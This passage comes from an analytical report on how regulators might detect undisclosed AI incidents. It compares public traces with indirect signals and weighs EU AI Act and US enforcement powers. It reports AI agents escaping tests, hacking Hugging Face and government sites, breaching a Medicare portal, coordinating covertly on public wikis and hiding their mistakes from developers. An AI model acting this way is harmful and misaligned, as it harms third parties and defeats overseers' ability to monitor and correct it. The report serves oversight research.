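
A new procedure OpenAI announced the same day helps explain the omission. The company promised to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. It set no such deadline for complex cases, which generally involve third parties. If OpenAI follows this procedure, incidents that harm other organisations will tend to become public last.

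### What outsiders found in public records

Outside researchers had begun to find incidents without help from the developers. On 4 September, Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues reported that OpenAI agents had exchanged thousands of messages on public wikis while working on a research test (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*).

According to Fortune (2026), the main site was a largely dormant German programming wiki that the agents had used for about two months. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* adds that OpenAI had reportedly known about this for weeks.

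Within hours of the report's release, volunteers, including an independent researcher in Germany, began identifying further sites (Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026)). By 9 September, six sets of investigators had found more than ten other sites, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026).

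On 23 September, the research organisation Transluce published *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of public records from a web security service that scans websites. The researchers identified about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents. The evidence goes back to 6 March or earlier, at least two months before the Hugging Face attack, the wiki messages and the RubyGems incident, and includes three attempts to hack providers of public data. The researchers linked at least some of the activity to agents that others had attributed to OpenAI.

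One of the three targets was the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency. Agents tried to hack its website on 20 and 21 June, within days of the Medicare breach. A search of the scan records at the end of June could have found this attempt about six weeks before OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach. Nobody is known to have made such a search, probably because nobody had a reason to.

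Two more investigations followed within days. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, added records from a Portuguese web archive and found failed hacking attempts against the US Department of Education and Canada's national library and archives. They found no case of agents obtaining non-public information.

The security company Asymmetric Security then investigated for 48 hours using only public data. It found that agents had targeted 55 websites between March and 20 September, according to *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026). The evidence had gone unnoticed for months but was easy to find once people knew what to search for.

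### The dates side by side

For each incident, the last column of the table lists the indirect signals that appeared after somebody at the company knew about it and before the public did.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When it became public | Who made it public | Indirect signals in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | 9–13 July | Warning signs in late May, the attack itself on 20 July | Attack on 16 July, OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Two exits from safety or policy roles |
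| Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 23 September | Australia's prime minister | Paused training, Astra's delay and executive exits, all with other explanations |
| German wiki | From late May | Reportedly weeks before publication | 4 September | Outside researchers | Much the same as for Medicare |
| Attempts on public data providers | 25 May–21 June | Unclear | 23 September | Transluce | Impossible to match without a date |
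| Gemini and three companies | May | Late July | 18 September | *The Wall Street Journal* | None known that pointed to an incident |
| Anthropic's three incidents | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July, with a fourth later | Anthropic | None known |
| OpenAI's six reports | From October 2025 | Unclear | 16 September | OpenAI | Impossible to match without a date |

Affected parties made two of these seven cases public, outside researchers two, the developers two and a newspaper one. No case came to light because someone noticed a delayed model release, a rewritten policy, a resignation or a job advertisement. Indirect evidence may have played some part in the Google case, because the *Journal* may have learned of it from an insider.

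If each incident is counted separately, however, the developers' own announcements cover at least ten, four from Anthropic and six from OpenAI. That is more than Hugging Face, the Australian government and the *Journal* revealed between them. Developers can group small incidents into one announcement, while a victim normally reports only the incident that affected it.

The person who made an incident public was not always the one who found it. Albanese announced the Medicare breach, but his government knew of it only because OpenAI had searched its own records. Irregular told Google about the Gemini incidents before any journalist did.

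Many of the discoveries also had the same origin. OpenAI's admission of 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its records, and on 27 July Anthropic told Irregular what it had found. OpenAI found the Medicare breach when the attack led it to review its earlier tests and training. Anyone trying to predict new disclosures in August would have done well just to assume that other developers would find incidents like OpenAI's once they looked.

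### How direct traces compare with indirect signals

A direct trace can exist even if the developer doesn't know about the incident. Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did, and the scan records from June were available before OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach. Indirect signals can't reveal an incident until the developer knows about it. Direct traces are also more specific, because they usually have a date and a target, whereas a resignation is compatible with almost any kind of trouble.

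However, victims often fail to notice a breach. Services Australia had not detected its breach when OpenAI emailed the agency 84 days later. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything either. Of the four victims for which this is clear, only Hugging Face caught the intruder.

Somebody may also remove the evidence without recognising it. The malicious software package that Claude published stayed online for about an hour before the PyPI registry's security systems removed it automatically. Nobody connected the package with Anthropic until the company did so itself. A moderator of the German wiki had deleted many of the agents' posts before the researchers published their findings.

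A trace may show what happened without showing who was responsible. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but criminals also use agents, so this alone did not show that an AI developer was responsible. About 98.5% of the nearly 17,000 agent edits on the wiki came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. OpenAI often uses Azure, but so do many other companies. Later, in October, an entry in Transluce's *Incident Investigations* described unusual searches of historical newspapers and listed both the model and its operator as unknown.

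The evidence may also be incomplete. Asymmetric Security's *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) notes that some of the agents' methods erased records or made them inaccessible. The investigators therefore could not rule out from public information alone that agents had reached sensitive data.

Some incidents leave no outside evidence. Three of OpenAI's six reports describe behaviour that stayed within the company's own systems: instructions hidden in summaries, mistakes that models tried to conceal during training, and messages exchanged in an internal software repository. Outsiders could have learned of these only from OpenAI, an employee or some visible reaction.

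Indirect signals might be more useful in combination with a trace. If outsiders had known on 16 July that the agent belonged to one of five equally likely developers, the probability for each would have been 20%. An unexplained exit from a safety team at OpenAI would then have raised its probability to 27%, using the ratio of 1.5 suggested earlier. The same exit would raise a probability of 5% only to 7%. Most of the information here comes from the trace, and the signal helps a little in identifying who was responsible.

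In the real case, someone reasoning this way would have identified the right company partly by luck, because Heidecke did not leave in response to the attack.

### Whether the summer departures fell inside a disclosure gap

If OpenAI's first gap starts with the warning signs in late May, Achiam's and Heidecke's departures both fell inside it. The departures reported in late August overlapped with the Medicare gap. These overlaps are weak grounds for suspicion because gaps covered most of the summer, so departures could easily have fallen inside one by coincidence.

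The Hugging Face gap covered the first 56 of the 120 days between 26 May and 23 September, and the Medicare gap covered the last 42. A gap was therefore open on 98 days, or 82% of the period, even without counting the German wiki. If somebody had resigned from OpenAI on a random day in that period, the chance of it falling inside a gap would have been about four in five.

OpenAI's ordinary rate of departures supports the same conclusion. Business Insider counted twelve executive departures in the seven and a half months to mid-August, or about three every eight weeks. If executives left independently at that steady rate, at least one would leave in 95% of eight-week periods. At least one departure during the Hugging Face gap was therefore almost certain, whether or not the incident affected staff.

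Comparing the rates of departures inside and outside the gaps would be a better test, but only 22 days of that period lay outside both gaps. About one executive would normally leave in that time, so a single extra resignation would double the outside rate, and the comparison would reveal almost nothing.

It would also help to know who left that summer. The team that saw the agents' behaviour in May had reason to be alarmed, but most of the company presumably did not. Nobody has shown that anyone who left was on that team or knew what it had seen.

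Between its earliest incident in April and the start of its review in July, Anthropic took Fable 5 offline and revised its safety policy. Neither action was a reaction to the incident, but an observer comparing the dates could easily mistake both for signs of it.

### Why these cases can't supply a likelihood ratio

All seven cases were eventually disclosed. The table would not include an incident that a developer discovered in August and is still concealing, so the known gaps are probably shorter than the typical gap for all incidents, including those that remain hidden.

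The short gaps before these incidents became public may make the indirect signals look less useful than they are. Anthropic's gap lasted a week and the Medicare gap six weeks, but the increase in security hiring after ordinary data breaches took about three months to appear. A company that hides an incident for a year has much more time to postpone a model, change a policy or lose the people who objected. The signals could work better for such incidents, but there are no known cases from 2026 to test this on.

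The seven cases are also not independent tests, because five involve OpenAI and many of the discoveries followed from the Hugging Face attack. An outsider who misunderstood how OpenAI behaves after an incident would make the same mistake in several cases.

Some of the dates depend on what the developers reported. METR (2026) and the research group Redwood Research sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days to investigate the attack, and they focused mostly on 7 to 13 July. The late-May observation and the alert of 27 June therefore rest mainly on OpenAI's account. The Australian documents are better evidence of when the government learned of the Medicare breach than of when OpenAI first did.

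Hindsight is another problem. Someone who searches after an incident is public already knows which company and which weeks to examine, and will find departures that would have attracted little attention at the time. In a fair test, the observer would write down the probability that each developer has an undisclosed incident every month and check the forecasts later.

The most serious limit is that nobody can count false alarms, because there were no quiet periods. OpenAI's disclosures and the outside investigations put at least one incident in every quarter from October 2025 to September 2026, so any delay or resignation at OpenAI in that year fell in the same quarter as an incident.

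If the test covered only severe incidents, some quarters would have no known case, but they might still contain unknown ones. Before 23 July, Anthropic's second quarter would also have looked free of incidents. Researchers could be more confident that a quarter had none if an outside auditor had searched the developer's logs and found nothing.

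## What other regulators found when they chose inspections by indirect signs

Regulators in some other fields inspect thousands of similar businesses, including some that gave no cause for suspicion. Researchers can use the records to count false alarms as well as correct warnings. Researchers who study AI incidents lack such records.

### Workplace injuries and an inspection lottery

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace safety law in the United States. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024) reports that OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee. From 1999 to 2014, OSHA chose some inspections through a programme called Site-Specific Targeting. Each year it surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries and listed those that had reported the highest injury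 rates two years earlier. Many local offices couldn't visit every workplace on their list, so software picked some at random.

This lottery let researchers measure the effect of inspections. OSHA otherwise sends inspectors to dangerous places, so a simple comparison would show more injuries at inspected workplaces and make inspections look useless. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, compared listed workplaces picked in the lottery with those that were not. They estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries (those that keep somebody off work) over five years, a reduction of 9%.

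The researchers then estimated how many injuries OSHA would have prevented by choosing different workplaces to inspect. They used half of the 16,141 cases to train a model that predicted a workplace's future injuries from its past injuries, size, industry and inspection history. In the other half, they took the workplaces that the model ranked highest and again compared those chosen by lottery with the rest. The difference showed how many injuries an inspection prevents at such workplaces. They multiplied this by the number of inspections OSHA could carry out, and repeated the procedure on 250 random splits of the data.

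If OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, had inspected the workplaces where a machine-learning model predicted the most injuries, it would have prevented 2.1 times as many injuries as its actual programme did, according to the passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). Inspecting those where the model expected an inspection to help most would have prevented 2.2 times as many. Inspecting those with the most injuries over the previous four years would have prevented 1.9 times as many, without any machine learning. OSHA used a single year's injury rate, which is noisy, so its list included workplaces that had merely had a bad year. Part of the gain probably also came from choosing larger workplaces, because OSHA ranked workplaces by injuries per 100 workers while the alternatives counted total injuries.

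The size of the effect is less certain than these ratios suggest. Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, reports in its review, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, that the study's preplanned analysis found a fall of only 3%. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a result at least that large about 7% of the time, so Arnold Ventures called it "not yet strong evidence". The published figure is larger mainly because it adjusts for workplaces that OSHA picked but never inspected, and for those it passed over but inspected later.

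OSHA relied on injury figures that employers reported themselves. Employers had a reason to underreport, because a workplace just above the cutoff for the main list was 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected than one just below. But Johnson and colleagues found no bunching of reported rates just under the cutoff, which would have appeared if managers had been adjusting their figures. The cutoffs usually changed every year and applied to two-year-old data, so managers could hardly aim for them. OSHA also audited a random sample of employers' records, imposed large fines for inaccurate ones, and deliberately listed some workplaces that had reported very few injuries or hadn't replied.

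The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013) argued that targeting by injury rate alone sent inspectors to many fully compliant firms. It argued that this approach also missed firms whose rates were low because they reported inaccurately or because their hazards hadn't yet hurt anyone badly. An AI developer with no reported incidents could likewise be reporting inaccurately or have hazards that haven't yet caused serious harm.

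### Restaurant reviews

Online restaurant reviews are closer than injury rates to the signals that outsiders have about AI developers. Injury rates record the harm itself, while restaurant customers see the dining room but not the kitchen. Kang, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2013), in *Where Not to Eat?*, matched 152,000 Yelp reviews of 1,756 Seattle restaurants with about 13,000 hygiene inspections. They trained a model on the words in the reviews to distinguish the worst offenders from restaurants with no violations. Words such as "gross", "sticky" and "smell" indicated dirty restaurants.

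The model was right 83% of the time, compared with 72% for one that used only past inspections. Predictions from a restaurant's average star rating were little better than chance. The press covered the idea that reviews could direct inspectors, and health departments in several large cities experimented with reviews or tweets.

Altenburger and Ho (2019), in *Is Yelp Actually Cleaning Up the Restaurant Industry?*, obtained the original code and found two problems. The model had been trained and tested on only 612 inspections, 306 from each extreme, with no restaurants that had middling scores. The 306 clean results were also taken in file order instead of at random, so the same restaurants appeared repeatedly, and a model could score well by learning words peculiar to one restaurant, such as its name. The table shows what happened when they corrected the sampling.

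| Inspections used | Accuracy from review text | Accuracy from past inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Original 612 | 83% | 72% |
| 612, with the clean results drawn at random | 69% | 71% |
| All 13,000 or so | 62% | 67% |

The last row averages the accuracy for dirty and other restaurants, so a coin toss would again score 50%. If the review model were equally accurate for both groups, its likelihood ratio would be 62 ÷ 38, or about 1.6. Only 2.3% of inspections found a restaurant in the worst group, so a warning from the model would raise the probability that a restaurant is in that group from 2.3% to 3.7%. With the original accuracy of 83%, a warning would have raised it to about 10%.

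Altenburger and Ho also tested whether Yelp reviews add anything to what a health department already knows. They predicted the full inspection score from cuisine, location and past inspections, with and without the Yelp data. The Yelp data did not significantly improve the predictions.

Reviews can also direct inspectors towards the wrong restaurants. Altenburger and Ho reported in Food Safety News (2019) that customers in New York and Seattle were more likely to complain about Asian restaurants than about others with the same inspection score. A department that followed the complaints would inspect Asian restaurants more often without good reason. In *When Algorithms Import Private Bias into Public Enforcement*, they tested a statistical correction for this problem and found that it may work poorly when the groups differ too much in other characteristics.

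Signals about AI developers may have a similar bias, based on fame rather than ethnicity. Journalists report OpenAI's departures and delays in detail, so a regulator that counted press reports would find more signals at OpenAI than at a less famous developer with the same number of incidents.

INFORMS's *Can Online Reviews Replace Health Inspectors?* (2026) describes a study of New York restaurants in which Chiara Farronato and Georgios Zervas found that reviews were informative about problems customers experience directly, such as pests and spoiled food, but revealed little about less visible ones. Restaurants with more visibility on review sites also had fewer violations of the kind customers notice. If AI developers responded in the same way, outside scrutiny would mostly reduce incidents that reach other people's computers, and would have less effect on those in which an agent deceives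 its own developer.

### A field trial in Boston

In an eight-week test in early 2016, Boston gave its restaurant inspectors lists that mixed restaurants from three sources: the inspectors' own rankings, a ranking by average past violations, and a machine-learning model that also used Yelp data. *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019) compares the violations found at restaurants from each source, giving more weight to serious ones.

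Restaurants that the inspectors chose themselves averaged 8.2 points, those from the simple ranking averaged 12.2, and those from the model averaged 12.7. The difference between the ranking and the model was too small to distinguish from chance. As with OSHA, most of the gain came from using past records consistently.

But inspectors visited 61% of the restaurants they had chosen themselves and only about 31% of those from the other two lists. The published version, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024), concluded that the better predictions did not lead to better decisions. Inspectors overrode the recommendations partly to pursue the department's other aims, without improving the results. A regulator that scored AI developers by their outward signs could have the same difficulty if its staff trusted their own impressions more than the scores.

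### Employee reviews and corporate misconduct

Employees see more of a company's inner workings than customers do. In *Tone at the Bottom*, Campbell and Shang (2021) studied whether anonymous reviews on Glassdoor, where staff rate their employers, could indicate the risk of misconduct. Their data covered more than 4,000 listed companies from 2008 to 2016 and a vocabulary of over 11,500 words, according to Wadds' *Glassdoor reviews as a signal of corporate misconduct*. An algorithm learned which words tended to come before a violation.

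The measure was based on words including "favoritism", "hostile", "strict" and "bureaucracy", according to Good Jobs First, whose database of corporate violations the researchers used. It gave at least a year's warning. It also tracked the misconduct at Wells Fargo, which regulators caught in 2016 after staff had opened about two million fake accounts.

Most of these words describe a workplace rather than an offence, so, like the complaints about OpenAI's monitoring, they are better evidence that a company is prone to problems than that a particular event occurred. The measure was also trained on violations that came to light. If unhappy employees are more likely to report their employer, the words could partly predict which companies get caught rather than which ones break the rules.

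A separate study, described in the CLS Blue Sky Blog post *Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction*, found that employees' overall ratings of their companies fell by 0.20 standard deviations during years of misconduct. The fall was concentrated among older employees, those in the headquarters' state and those likely to be managers. The researchers inferred that these employees knew more about what was going on.

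A fall of that size is a useful pattern across 4,000 companies but weak evidence about any one of them. If companies' ratings followed a bell curve and misconduct lowered them by 0.20 standard deviations, a company with misconduct would be about 1.4 times as likely as another to rank in the lowest tenth. Ratings would be even weaker evidence of an incident at an AI developer, because the few employees who know about it would write only a handful of the reviews.

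### Estimating what nobody detected

All the studies of misconduct so far depend on cases that somebody discovered. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, estimates how many go undiscovered. It uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, in 2002 after the scandal at its client Enron. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to examine the old accounts closely. These companies came under extra scrutiny because of their former auditor, whether or not anyone suspected them individually.

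If fraud had been equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies, any difference in how much came to light would reflect the extra scrutiny. Suppose investigators exposed fraud at 6% of the former Andersen clients and 2% of the others. Normal scrutiny would then have caught less than a third of the frauds, because even the new auditors must have missed some.

The actual estimate was also about one third. It implies that roughly 10% of large listed US companies commit securities fraud in a given year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%. An earlier draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), put detection at one quarter and fraud at one company in seven. The result therefore depends somewhat on the method, but more on the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies.

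The Hugging Face attack prompted a similar search of old records at Anthropic, but no one can estimate a detection rate from one company's results. Outsiders could have begun to estimate one if every developer had searched the same kinds of records in the same month and published the results.

### How nuclear inspectors use open sources

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Its problem is more like an AI regulator's, because it deals with few states and even fewer secret programmes. After the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside the facilities they had been visiting. The agency then began to look for undeclared activities as well as checking declared ones.

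Analysts at the International Atomic Energy Agency compare a state's declarations with inspection results, scientific papers, trade data, news reports and commercial satellite images. If something doesn't fit, the agency asks the state to explain. If the state has accepted the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement, inspectors can also request access to further sites, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take samples. Under the protocol, the agency may not draw a conclusion about an inconsistency until the state has had a chance to clarify it.

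Papers by current and former staff of Egypt's atomic energy authority suggested that the country had carried out nuclear experiments it hadn't reported. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited the sites and took samples. In February 2005, the IAEA reported that Egypt had repeatedly failed to declare nuclear material and activities, but that what inspectors had seen so far was consistent with Egypt's account. The papers gave inspectors good reason to investigate, but could not have shown whether the experiments were part of a weapons programme.

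An inspection can also be inconclusive. In 2004, satellite images showed that Iran had demolished a site at Lavisan-Shian, in Tehran. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found no nuclear material in their soil samples, but the agency noted that the demolition would have made such material very hard to detect. An AI regulator that found no trace of an incident in a developer's logs would need to know whether anyone could have deleted or altered the logs.

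The IAEA doesn't appear to have published how many of its open-source leads came to nothing, so its experience can be used as a guide to procedure but not to calculate a likelihood ratio.

### How far frontier AI meets the same conditions

The OSHA study worked because there were many similar workplaces. With only five AI developers, it would take about 800 years to collect 16,141 company-quarters. Test runs are far more numerous than companies and more alike, so researchers with access to them could learn which kinds of task tend to end in an escape. That would help a regulator decide which logs to read, but it wouldn't help them decide which company to suspect.

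Targeting is also less necessary when there are few companies to inspect. OSHA has to choose among millions of workplaces, whereas an AI regulator could examine every frontier developer every year. It would not have time to read everything, since OpenAI's review alone covered billions of runs, so outside signals could still help it decide which company to visit first and which weeks to examine.

Known outcomes are scarcer for AI developers than for workplaces or restaurants. OSHA had injury logs, and Seattle had inspection scores for ordinary restaurants as well as terrible ones, but the public record on AI consists mostly of incidents serious or embarrassing enough to attract attention. Comparing OpenAI's summer of 2026 with a calm period elsewhere would repeat the Yelp study's mistake of comparing only extremes, because a signal that separates the extremes may be useless for the cases in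 between.

Nobody carries out random inspections of AI developers, so a regulator can't learn whether its signals find incidents more often than random selection would. Suppose it opened ten inquiries after suspicious departures and found three severe incidents. If three in ten randomly chosen quarters also had a severe incident, the regulator would have done just as well by choosing at random.

Reading random transcripts would not solve this, because severe incidents are too rare. If each of Anthropic's four incidents took up one of its 141,006 test runs, an auditor who read 3,000 runs at random would have had about an 8% chance of seeing any. For a random inspection, auditors would therefore have to choose a company and period at random, then search all the relevant logs with automated tools.

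Many of the signals are also easy to manipulate. Kang and colleagues found more signs of fake reviews at restaurants with worse hygiene scores. A developer controls its release dates, the wording of its policies and where it advertises jobs. With so few companies under observation, each would soon learn which signals the regulator was counting. Resignations are harder to control, and traces on other people's machines are harder still. OSHA's experience suggests that even self-reported figures can be useful if the regulator audits some of them at random and punishes false ones.

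The finding that applies best to AI is that past records are useful for choosing inspections. They did almost as well as machine learning at OSHA and in Boston, and better than reviews in Seattle. The equivalent for AI would be several years of records of incidents and near misses, which every developer would have to keep to the same standard.

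## How regulators could use the signals to open inquiries into AI developers

A regulator needs less evidence to ask a question than to impose a fine, so it can act on signals that would not prove anything in court. This works only if the law allows the regulator to ask and the company has a reason to answer truthfully.

### What the European Commission can ask

Articles 89 to 93 of the EU AI Act set out the European Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose AI models. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, handles most of the enforcement.

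| Article | What it allows | Who can start it | What they need first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89(1) | Monitoring of compliance | AI Office | Nothing |
| 89(2) | A complaint | A company that builds on the model | A reasoned claim that the provider broke the rules |
| 90 | An alert about a model | The scientific panel | "Reason to suspect" a concrete risk, or that the model belongs in the most powerful class |
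| 91 | A request for information | Commission | A need for the information to assess compliance |
| 92 | An evaluation of a model | AI Office, after consulting a board of member states | Insufficient answers under Article 91, or a systemic risk to investigate |
| 93 | Safeguards, restrictions or withdrawal | Commission | A judgement that the measure is necessary and appropriate |

The Commission doesn't have to suspect anything before it requests information from a provider. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, it can demand the documents that the EU AI Act requires the provider to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide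 annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Office needs more justification to evaluate a model than to request information. Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, it can evaluate a model if a provider's answers were insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for a danger of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the access to include model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and everything the provider's own employees can reach. This access does not include a right to search the provider's offices, so officials who wanted the logs of an old training run would probably have to request them under Article 91.

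Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider for safeguards if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The Commission can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases it can order interim measures before opening proceedings, but it needs initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act, and an unexplained delay would be far too weak.

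Under the Act, only those who bring a matter to the Commission need prior suspicion. The scientific panel consists of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Scientific Panel*. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel's alerts must describe the relevant facts and may include information it gathered itself. At least a simple majority of members must agree to issue an alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. The panel could cite traces that agents left in public web records, but it would struggle to base an alert on resignations because an alert must concern a particular model.

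A journalist or researcher who notices a signal has no formal channel for reporting it. Anyone can use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, but not for complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which set out model providers' duties. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts those complaints, including ones about unreported serious incidents, but only from companies that build on a model, and they must identify themselves. Employees can use the anonymous whistleblower tool. Everyone else can only write to the AI Office informally or publish what they have found.

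### What American regulators can ask

California's SB 53 gives the public a reporting channel that the EU lacks. The state's Office of Emergency Services must let members of the public, as well as developers, report critical safety incidents. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. A report has to include the date, a short description and why the event qualifies. Somebody with a direct trace of an incident might be able to supply these details, but somebody who had only noticed three resignations could not.

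The same office could use large developers' confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally to interpret a signal. For example, if a company's last summary described agents with wide access and little supervision, resignations from its monitoring team would be more worrying. But the summaries may leave out such details.

Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, by suing for a civil penalty. SB 53 has no equivalent of Article 91, but under general state law the attorney general can issue subpoenas before filing a case, even on thin evidence. In 1950 the US Supreme Court held that an agency with investigative powers may use them merely to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law, and California's courts have followed that reasoning. A subpoena must still concern a possible violation. Few of the incidents of 2026 clearly met California's definition, so the attorney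 general might do better to ask whether a company followed its own safety framework.

New York and Illinois can't use their new laws to question a developer until 1 January 2027.

No federal regulator appears to have a specific power to ask about AI incidents. The closest substitute is the Federal Trade Commission's power to order companies to file written reports without accusing them of anything. In September 2025 it questioned seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, about companion chatbots. Because the commission is responsible for consumer protection and competition, it might have difficulty justifying an inquiry into an agent's escape from a sandbox. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026), a Senate bill of September 2026 would create an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per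 day.

### The Commission's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. Two days later, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the letters were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of the most powerful models got extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

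Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, listed the topics as security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

In October, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further requests about the attack on Hugging Face and the three incidents that Anthropic had found in July. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient. It wanted more detail about the breaches and to know whether they had affected any organisations in the EU, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

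The August letters went to many companies at once, after several widely reported hacking incidents. The October letters concerned incidents that the two companies had already disclosed. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a delayed release, a resignation or a job advertisement prompted the questions.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. If the exemption applies, the Commission can do little about most internal incidents, even when the signals are strong.

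Virkkunen said on 9 October that the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists AI acting outside human control among the risks the rules address. Stanciuc reports one possible legal argument, that the escapes show a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument seems stronger for the Hugging Face attack than for a test of an unreleased model, because one of the models involved in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a public version.

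Press reports differed on whether a formal investigation had begun. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. On 6 December, Stanciuc quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, so it had not yet opened formal proceedings. Bloomberg's sources expected those to open in December or January.

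This distinction barely affects what the Commission can ask, because the implementing regulation lets it use its powers before it opens proceedings. It does affect penalties. Before it can fine a company, the Commission must send preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It normally has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, so an early letter also gives the Commission more time.

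### Matching the response to the evidence

A regulator would need a rule for how far to go on weak evidence if it is to act before a company discloses anything. One possibility is a series of five escalating steps. For each step, the table shows roughly how likely a severe undisclosed incident should be before the regulator takes it.

| Step | What the regulator does | Typical evidence | Probability |
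|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Saves public documents and records signals | None, or a signal with a good explanation | About 5% |
| Informal question | Asks the company for an explanation | One unexplained signal | About 10% |
| Preservation request | Asks the company to keep certain records | Several signals that probably don't share a cause | About 20% |
| Formal request | Demands specific records and answers | A specific account from an insider, or a partial direct trace | 25–50% |
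| On-site evaluation | Examines models and systems directly | Documents, a trace that points to the company, or evasive answers | Above 50% |

The AI Act provides for informal questions, which it calls a "structured dialogue". Neither the Act nor its implementing regulation mentions requests to preserve records, so a company in the EU could refuse one, although the Commission could demand the records themselves under Article 91. In the United States, a company that expects a lawsuit generally has to keep relevant evidence, so a preservation request from an attorney general would be harder to refuse.

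A regulator can send a preservation request without accusing anyone, and the request is a small burden if it covers a short period. If a company deletes its logs after a few weeks, the regulator should send the request before or with the informal question. Otherwise the question may alert the company while logs that could serve as evidence are still being deleted.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose a developer announces a model for January, misses the date and gives no reason. With a likelihood ratio of 2.5, the delay raises the probability of a severe undisclosed incident from 5% to 12%. The AI Office asks informally what happened, and the company replies that it needed more time for quality checks. A company would be about equally likely to give this answer whether or not it had had an incident, so the probability stays at 12%.

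In February, three of the ten people who monitor the company's agents resign without new jobs. On their own, the resignations might have a likelihood ratio of 4, but a troubled product could explain both them and the delay, so the office uses 2. The probability of an undisclosed incident rises to 21%, and the office asks the company to keep its agent logs from December to February.

In March, an employee reports through the whistleblower tool that, according to a colleague, an agent got out of a test on 9 December. A specific second-hand account might justify a likelihood ratio of 5, but the office uses 3 because the resignations may have started rumours within the company. This raises the probability of an incident to 44%. The office sends a formal request for the logs and monitoring alerts from the week of 9 December. It also asks for the same records from two other weeks, so that the company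 can't tell which date somebody reported.

The reply could include a log showing that staff had designed the escape as a test. If the office would receive such a log in 80% of cases without an incident and 5% of cases with one, the probability of an incident falls to just under 5%, and the office closes the inquiry.

Suppose instead that the logs for 9 and 10 December are missing, even though the company had agreed to keep them. If logs go missing in 20% of cases with an incident and 5% of cases without one, the probability of an incident rises to 76%. The office now has a legal ground for an evaluation, since Article 92 applies when the answers to a request are insufficient.

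In this example, the delay and resignations raised the probability only to 21%. The rest of the increase came from the employee's account and the company's records, but the signals had led the office to ask for the logs before anyone came forward.

### The cost of a needless letter

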